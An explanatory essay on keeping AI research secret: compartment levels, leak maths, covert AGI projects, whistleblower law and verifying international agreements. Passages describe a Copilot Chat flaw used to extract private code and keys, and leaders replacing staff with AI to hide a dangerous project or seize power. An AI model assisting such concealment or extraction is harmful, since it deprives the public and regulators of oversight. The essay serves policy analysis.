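The experts considered human sources the most serious threat. AI researchers are used to discussing their work, and conferences give strangers a good reason to ask about it. Researchers may also not know which details are secret. The experts thought even amateurs could use some routes, such as former employees and exposed passwords, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

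### Compartments, level by level

Compartmentalisation is the main defence for research insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary company whose training team has found a much cheaper way to train models. A researcher on the data team needs to know how the savings depend on the data, because her team is deciding what to collect next.

With no protection, she asks a colleague on Slack. He pastes the entire method into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it on her laptop. At level one, the company has encryption and secure logins, but she can still open the training team's files herself, and so can anyone who steals any employee's password.

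At level two, only the training team can open its files. The team's leader sends her a summary of how the savings vary with the data but leaves out the method. No software enforces this, so it depends on managers' judgement. A thief with her password would get the summary and her own team's files.

Level three makes the arrangement formal. Each compartment has a list of authorised people, its own NDA and a codeword that, like METR's animal codenames, gives no hint of what it refers to. A member of the training team writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel. Monitoring software raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged information before. An insider who tried to collect secrets from several teams would leave a record of such requests.

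At level four, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controlled all the data team's servers still couldn't read the training team's files. Two people have to approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked.

At level five, the teams work in separate secure buildings, and she doesn't know who is on the other team. She sends her question to an administrator, two members of the training team write the answer, and a security officer checks it. Two people then carry the answer to her building on a storage device. A spy would have to recruit someone in each compartment to learn everything.

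A summary may still give away the secret. If the method works because of an unusual choice of data, a truthful answer to her question reveals most of it, and a good researcher could guess the rest. If the company withholds the answer, her team may collect the wrong data.

Compartments also slow people down. If she asks one such question a week, and each answer takes three working days instead of ten minutes, she would be waiting for an answer on about 150 days a year.

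### Working at levels four and five

Levels one and two interfere little with daily work, and level three is similar to what defence contractors already do. The top two levels would change how a research company operates.

At level four, staff who know important insights would need permission to travel abroad. They would have to tell the company about relationships that could expose them to pressure, and take holidays so that a substitute might notice anything wrong. Reviewers would check their papers and social media posts. Guards might search their bags when they left a secure area, and staff could work remotely only from a few approved offices.

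At level five they could discuss the insights only inside secure premises, and might have to live on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments at a time. Access would require a security clearance or an equivalent check, and the insights would not routinely be shared with foreign nationals. Some of these measures would take years to prepare and might need government help.

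Sella Nevo's claim that the strictest rules would affect only small groups is more convincing for weights than for ideas. He told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to a leading model's full weights. But he and his colleagues accept in the 2026 study that protecting information spread across people, conversations and documents requires broader restrictions than protecting one file.

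The experts disagreed about physical security and about rules that would slow research. Some from a cybersecurity background doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies thought them essential against states. Both sides generally accepted that strong security required the strict measures and that these were expensive, but they differed on whether the secrets justified them.

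All of this is expert judgement. Neither RAND study measured whether companies at level three lose fewer secrets than companies at level two, and nobody has tested how level five affects research at an AI company. Only one of the 20 experts consulted about insights was listed as specialising in AI research, so the group was better qualified to judge attacks than the effect on research. The levels are most useful as a checklist of weaknesses, and a company can't infer its leak rate from the level it meets.

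### AI assistants that can search everything

An AI assistant that can read all of a company's code and documents can undo the company's compartments, because someone who isn't allowed to open a file may be able to learn what it contains by asking the assistant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly concerned about this.

Suppose 50 people know a training method, and the company gives all 2,000 of its staff an AI assistant that can access the relevant files. The number of people who could learn the method rises from 50 to 2,000, though most will never ask. Some may learn part of it without asking, when the assistant completes a line of code as the training team would have written it. They won't know this part is secret, so they have no reason to keep quiet about it.

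If a company's AI assistant looks up files to answer a question, the company can restrict it to files the person asking is allowed to open. This doesn't work if the assistant learned the material during training, because its weights contain some of that knowledge no matter who asks. The company would have to keep secret material out of the training data, or train a separate assistant for each compartment. RAND's level two includes controls on using insights as training data. Level four bans coding assistants that send information to outside companies.

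Outsiders can exploit an assistant's access too. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat that let an attacker extract access keys and code from private repositories.

Assistants may also help a company catch leakers if it records what each employee asks them. An employee who suddenly asks about several projects unrelated to her own is easier to notice in those records than in conversations over lunch.

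### What companies have promised

Anthropic and OpenAI published safety policies in 2023 that promised stronger security for more dangerous models. RAND researchers observed in 2024 that such policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. Google DeepMind's policy used its own security scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant defence against top-priority attacks by the most capable states. Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in Situational Awareness, his 2024 essays on the future of AI, that the company rated itself 0.

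When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard in May 2025, it said it had put more than 100 security controls in place, including two-person approval for access to weights and preliminary limits on the speed of outgoing data. These resemble measures from RAND's levels three and four. But the standard was meant mainly to stop criminals and other attackers without state backing, so it fell well short of level four as a whole.

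Promises about research ideas have been vaguer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most leading developers might already follow the practices at the two lowest levels. The events of 2026 cast some doubt on this, because level two requires staff to share sensitive research only with teams that need it, and OpenAI reportedly did not ensure that. OpenAI says it has since restricted access.

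The break-ins of 2026 also suggest that weights are better protected than ideas, since intruders reached OpenAI's code and Anthropic's messages but apparently didn't reach either company's weights. No outsider has confirmed that either company could stop a determined state from stealing its weights. The companies also write their own policies and can change them.

### How long a secret has to last

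Secrecy pays if the secret outlasts its value. An insight's shelf life is the time until it stops giving its owner an advantage.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Suppose a research insight is also worth keeping secret for four months. If 2,000 insiders know it and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the secret's half-life is about four months, so it has a roughly even chance of lasting long enough. Even if it leaks, the company has usually had some use of it first, so on average the secret holds for 73% of the four months. If only 200 people know it, the chance of a leak in that time falls to about 6%.

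A secret can therefore be worth keeping even if it would almost certainly leak within a few years. However, the four-month gap is between whole models, so it doesn't show how long any one insight stays valuable. A company may use an insight for months before releasing the model, and a technique that leaves no trace in the product could stay valuable for years.

The gap also doesn't show how much has leaked, because developers of open models can also catch up by discovering the same technique themselves, by reading published research, or by training their model on a rival model's answers, which is called distillation. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released open models that rivalled leading American ones on several tests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this at least partly to DeepSeek's own technical innovations. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek also used distillation.

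Distillation copies a model's behaviour without copying its weights. A rival can do it as an ordinary customer, so neither a locked server nor a compartment prevents it. A company can limit how many questions each customer asks and watch for suspicious patterns, but it can't stop answering questions without giving up its product. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was also no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights. Researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries.

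When a rival starts using a company's idea, it is hard to tell whether the idea leaked or the rival discovered it independently. To help tell the difference, RAND's level four includes giving different groups slightly different versions of a secret document. A rival might discover the same training method by itself, but it would be unlikely to choose the same arbitrary settings that appear in one version.

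Independent discovery reduces the benefit of stopping leaks. Let d be the yearly rate at which rivals would obtain the idea without a leak. The half-life of the company's exclusive use is then

ln 2 / (pN + d)

Suppose 200 people know an idea and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year. If rivals would take six months on average to find it themselves, d is 2 and the half-life is 3.8 months. Stopping every leak would extend that to only 4.2 months. If rivals would take five years on average, d is 0.2, and stopping every leak would double the half-life from about 21 months to 42. The strictest protection is therefore best used on ideas that rivals are unlikely to find soon and can't work out from the product.

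Stolen weights lose their commercial value quickly because newer models use better algorithms and more computing power. Developers use about five times as much computing power each year to train their best models, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. Combined with better algorithms, this makes the effective computing power behind leading models grow about fifteenfold a year, or two and a half times in four months.

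The weights may stay dangerous for longer. A model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't lose that ability when a better one comes out. But secrecy can delay the spread of such an ability only for a limited time. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, so more people have reason to acquire it. Keeping the first model's weights from them gives governments and companies time to prepare.

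### Should the companies lock down?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that American AI companies should tighten their security far beyond 2024 levels. He would start with the practices of secretive hedge funds. Later, as foreign governments put more effort into stealing AI, he would have researchers work in secure government-style facilities, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. Data centres would have no connection to outside networks. He argues that this level of security requires the government, which can vet staff more thoroughly and imprison those who leak.

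He thinks ideas need protection sooner than weights do. He thought stealing GPT-4 would have done little for China, but companies were already working on the ideas behind much more powerful systems. In 2024 he predicted that, without better security, the companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and we can't tell from the public record whether he was right. The Google conviction shows that valuable know-how was leaking, but not that the most important ideas were.

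His strongest argument is that companies could share their secrets with far fewer people. He estimated that thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, while probably only dozens at any one company needed the details of a given breakthrough. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year, cutting the number of insiders from 2,000 to 50 extends a secret's half-life from four months to almost 14 years. This requires need-to-know rules but no fences or guards. He accepts, however, that more people would still need to know the basic idea, which is sometimes all a rival needs.

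Aschenbrenner argues that quantitative trading firms prove companies can keep secrets that are short enough to tell in a conversation. People have told him that an hour's talk with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep it. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Firms that lost their advantage might have gone out of business, so the surviving firms are a biased sample. Many trading firms can also use non-compete clauses to keep departing employees away from rivals for months, but California voids such clauses.

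Critics of strict security say that it would slow American companies too much. Aschenbrenner replies that a country is better off making progress at 90% of full speed and keeping the results than going at full speed and losing everything. He is right about those two cases, but he assumes that security works perfectly and that everything leaks without it.

Suppose a company makes 100 advances a year, loses 40 of them to a rival, and keeps the other 60 to itself. If tighter security slows it by 10% and cuts the share that leaks to 10%, it makes 90 advances and keeps 81 of them to itself. But if only eight would have leaked without the extra security, it keeps 92 without it and at most 90 with it. A 10% slowdown is worthwhile only if more than 10% of the advances would otherwise leak, and a lockdown that halves the company's speed is worthwhile only if more than half would. Advances that the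 rival would soon have made itself shouldn't count as losses that security could prevent.

Aschenbrenner also points out that a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors, even if the country would gain if every company slowed down. This is a good argument for applying the same rules to every leading company. He adds that gradual changes now would be less disruptive than a sudden crackdown later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise advise companies that may need the top security levels to start work on buildings, vetting and supply chains years ahead.

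**Recruitment.** Engineers who dislike secrecy rules can work elsewhere, as Dean Ball warned. A company could keep most of them by applying strict rules only to the few dozen people who know the most important details. But these are often the researchers rivals most want to hire. If five of 50 leave for competitors because of the rules, their departure may do more damage than the leaks the rules prevent.

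**Foreign-born researchers.** AI Frontiers cites data suggesting that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China. The data classify researchers by where they earned their undergraduate degrees, which is only a rough guide to nationality. Even so, a project that admitted only Americans with a security clearance would exclude a large share of the best candidates, and it might be unable to complete background checks on many others. A standard government check can take months or years, while an insight may be valuable for only four months.

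Foreign ties do matter, since divided loyalties were the main motive for about a third of the known American spies who began after 1990. But nationality is a poor test of who will spy. Three of the four known spies at Los Alamos were Americans. Foreign researchers excluded now would also still know what they've learned, and some would probably take it to a competitor, perhaps in another country. Vetting everyone who needs the most sensitive details, and sharing those details with fewer people of any nationality, would reduce the risk without forcing out so many researchers.

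## Hiding AI development from the public and regulators

The access limits that keep a training method from competitors can also keep the public and regulators from learning that a company has built something dangerous, had a serious accident or started making very rapid progress.

A covert project is an AI development effort whose leaders hide its existence or progress from the public, regulators or other states. Progress is much easier to hide than existence. The public knows that OpenAI and Anthropic train models in huge data centres, but a satellite photo of one doesn't show what the newest model can do.

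### Could a company keep a breakthrough quiet?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a group of AI forecasters, argues in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a company could hide even the most important breakthrough for some months. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and expects that only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know about it at first. He guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it.

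The leaders might wait longer because they fear a public backlash, or expect competitors to speed up and the government to step in. Kokotajlo thinks they would still tell the president. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already supported it would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. Telling him adds one person to N and makes a leak by anyone else much less damaging to the project.

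AI systems could also take over much of the research. A company can record everything an AI worker does and erase its memory afterwards, and the AI worker has no friends at rival firms. The company could move engineers it no longer needed to other teams to avoid a wave of departures that might reveal the project. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power, warns that leaders who replace their staff with AI also remove potential whistleblowers.

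If someone did speak up, outsiders might not believe her. People constantly post exaggerated claims about AI online, and a true one would look similar. She would need to copy logs or internal documents as proof, as Snowden did, which would make her easier to catch. Forgeries will probably make outsiders even harder to convince. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will spread so much disinformation and noise that human sources will become more important to intelligence services. Journalists may likewise come to trust a named employee who answers questions more than an anonymous file.

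Many people could still expose the project, since leading models have taken hundreds of people to build. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The developers' lists probably leave out many others who would notice signs of such a project, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres.

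Customers and investors are weaker obstacles to secrecy. A company couldn't train its best models in secret if they had to learn from millions of users, but Kokotajlo doesn't expect this to be necessary. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars has to tell investors something, but it could show its results to only a few of them under an NDA, or pay for part of the work by selling weaker models.

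Data centres are hard to hide, but a company that already has them doesn't need to hide them. To detect a secret project, outsiders would have to work out that the company was using far more computing power than its public products required, and they lack most of the figures, which only the company has. Employees are therefore the most likely to expose a breakthrough, and automation would reduce their number.

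### From 2,000 people to 50

Suppose 2,000 people know about a covert project and AI systems then replace all but 50 of them. The table shows the chance that at least one person discloses the project within a year, for two values of the leak rate, p.

| People who know | If p is 1 in 1,000 | If p is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,254 (as many as Gemini's listed contributors) | 71% | Over 99.9% |
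| 287 (as many as GPT-4's) | 25% | 94% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |

At the same p of 1 in 1,000, the smaller staff cuts the risk from 86% to 5%. If the project needs to stay secret for only six months, the risk is about 2.5%.

But p would probably change too. Each of the 50 would see more of the project than most of the 2,000 did, and might know that nobody else was likely to warn the public. If the project looked dangerous, some could feel a duty to speak. p would have to rise fortyfold, to about 1 in 25, to cancel the effect of the smaller staff.

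Other changes would lower p. The leaders would choose the 50 partly for their loyalty and could give them large shareholdings. An investigator could question all 50, and an AI system could read all their messages. A company that plans for secrecy can arrange all this in advance, so p seems more likely to fall than to rise, unless the project does something its staff find outrageous.

AI systems working on a covert project might report it. Baker and colleagues suggest that an international agreement could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A developer could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and could report it.

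### Would secrecy blind only the public?

Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out about an American AGI project whether or not the American public does. He points to the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet government. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* offers some support for this. It describes a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government. Gladstone concluded that spies could steal or monitor well-guarded models in today's best data centres, and probably in those under construction. The study doesn't show that spies have done so.

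If Kokotajlo is right, secrecy does little to hold back the main foreign rival but leaves the AI's safety to a tiny group. A few dozen people would test whether the AI could be trusted, and a similarly small number of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. The group might misjudge the AI or use it to take power.

He once thought openness would make the race worse, but he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and he proposes that companies publish much more. In his AI Futures Project essay, he suggests that once a model reaches a certain score on agreed tests, its developer should post the best results of all its internal systems. The developer should also publish its argument that these systems are safe, let employees criticise that argument online without prior approval, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored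 access to the models it uses internally. He says he is not confident in these particular measures.

The history of the bomb project also gives a reason to doubt his argument. Stalin had known about the project for years, yet he ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima. A rival's spies may know about a breakthrough long before the rival's leaders believe it or put enough money into matching it, and a public announcement could change that. It would also inform states and companies that have no good spies.

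Leopold Aschenbrenner gives another reason for secrecy in Situational Awareness. He argues that a healthy lead over China would give the United States extra time to make AI safe. But the lead helps only if the company developing the AI slows down to use it, and a company working in secret has fewer outsiders pressing it to slow down.

The most serious objection to openness is that it could spread harmful techniques. A detailed account of how a model helped its testers design a pathogen could teach someone else to do the same. Even monitored access carries some risk. If 1 in 1,000 of the 10,000 researchers misused it each year, that would be ten people. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he would still keep the weights from them. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* favours openness about the research itself, so that people could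 learn what is frightening and stop doing it. But if governments later abandoned their restraint, dozens of laboratories might know how to build a dangerous system, rather than only a few.

A company can often tell the public what a model can do, and what went wrong with it, without explaining how it built the model or how to repeat the harm. Kokotajlo's case is strong for this kind of information but much weaker for methods. When the two can't be separated, the company could show the details to a regulator or outside evaluator in confidence.

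### What employees can lawfully disclose

An NDA cannot lawfully stop an American employee from reporting a suspected crime to the authorities. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 even lets her disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report securities violations to it. Neither rule protects her if she takes the secret to a newspaper. They also offer little protection to someone who has seen something dangerous but legal, and few laws limit what an AI company may build.

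OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, as well as to keep its information confidential. This non-disparagement clause covered even criticism based on public facts, and people who refused to sign the exit agreement risked losing equity they had already earned. Because the agreement itself was secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had promised not to voice them. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in 2024, expecting to give up most of his wealth.

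After the terms became public that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. It released former staff from the clause, except where the company had made the same promise in return. At least one of them hesitated to say so publicly because they had also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed. Former staff still had the ordinary duty to keep OpenAI's secrets.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. It applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power, and it covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, which roughly means a risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion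 in damage. They can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, and the company may not punish them for reporting or make them sign away the right to do so. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

SB 53 would not protect a sales engineer who came across the same danger, although other California laws protect employees who report suspected violations. SB 53 also gives no special protection to leaks to the press.

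The law also requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A company hiding a dangerous internal model might therefore have to mislead the state, and an employee who knew this would have a violation to report. But the state can keep these summaries confidential, so the public may not learn about a danger that the regulator knows about.

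Federal protection for AI whistleblowers depends mostly on rules written for other purposes, such as preventing securities fraud. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial danger that AI poses to public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. A researcher in San Francisco probably gains little from it, because it works through the national laws of EU members.

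Even an employee with a clear legal right to report may wait a long time for protection. If she is dismissed, she may have to prove in court that the company punished her for reporting, and the company can give other reasons for the dismissal, as OpenAI did when it dismissed three safety researchers in 2026.

### Thirty whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined how people come to report wrongdoing. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the motives.

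At least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed, and at least a third were executives, so choosing senior people for a covert project would not guarantee silence. At least 87% acted partly for moral reasons, 33% partly from a grudge and 27% partly for money. The low figure for money is weak evidence of how well rewards would work, since only four people used a procedure that could have paid them.

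At least 57% of those who spoke up suffered retaliation, at least 43% damaged their careers, and four received death threats. At least 40% also doubted that anyone would act on their report.

Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, while at least 83% made their last one outside it. Companies therefore often have a chance to fix the problem, or to silence the person, before outsiders hear about it. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuing and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years. With similar delays, a covert AI project that needed only six months would be finished before it was exposed.

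The study has the same weakness as Grimes's, because it includes only people who spoke up and got a result. It can't show how many colleagues knew and kept quiet, so it gives no estimate of p. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and they also note that famous cases may be unusual. For example, only 13% of their whistleblowers sought anonymity, but anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. Beri and Baker looked for evidence about colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little to publish as separate data.

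They recommend a government office for AI whistleblowers, with protection against retaliation, anonymous reporting and rewards. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, and they suggest that AI whistleblowers may need a higher share because researchers give up lucrative careers. The reward has to be smaller than the penalty, or an employee and her company could arrange a violation, collect the reward and split the profit.

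The office would also need enough staff. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and by one account only 30 to 50 employees handle them, or roughly 500 to 830 tips each. If the office were similarly understaffed, a warning about a fast-moving AI project could easily go unread until the project had finished.

### Insiders and international agreements

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would worry that the other was cheating. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check. Three use hardware in or near AI chips, much of which still needs to be developed. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, which all depend on large groups being hard to keep quiet.

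In the proposed whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared to the inspectors, so they would notice if it had left something out. They would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to cut off contact between them. Interviews could catch people who don't intend to reveal anything but give inconsistent answers.

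Suppose inspectors interview 20 of a laboratory's 300 staff, chosen at random. If 30 people know about a violation, the inspectors have an 89% chance of interviewing at least one of them. If only three know, the chance is 19%. The inspectors still have to notice that the person is lying. Baker and colleagues accept that a small, well-vetted and closely watched group could defeat these methods, and that automation would make such groups more practical.

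*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the use of spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year. The rating covers how soon governments could start using these methods, which might still miss a careful violator. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that AI research appears harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only chips and data centres leave much physical trace and research needs relatively few chips. It suggests sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit for a covert project. These could also make researchers suspicious of real offers.

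Large numbers of chips are easier to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the companies that own them. It predicts that further tracing will leave about a million unaccounted for, so the largest hidden cluster could contain roughly a million chips at most. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw about 130 megawatts and would be difficult but not impossible to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that disguising one as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than putting it under the sea, because deliveries and staff would attract little notice.

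Chip smuggling shows that an operation can become public while its size stays hidden. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had sent China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the central estimate.

The AI Futures Project tried to estimate how large a covert project could become under Plan A, its 2026 proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A covert project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the group, estimates in more detail that if China started a year before the deal,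 it could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The central figure, equal to about 1.5 million H100s, does not account for the chance that someone detects the covert project. The team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

The chance of exposure over a decade would depend heavily on the number of staff. If 500 people worked on the project for ten years and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it each year, the chance of exposure would be 39%. With 50 people, it would be 5%. If each of the 500 people instead had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, exposure would be almost certain. Nobody knows what the yearly chance per person would be in a state project whose staff risked prison or worse.

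By 2040, the Plan A scenario relies partly on better lie detectors to rule out covert projects. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing such lie detectors because of the potential for abuse. The leaders of a covert project could also use them on their own staff to find out who was planning to leak information.
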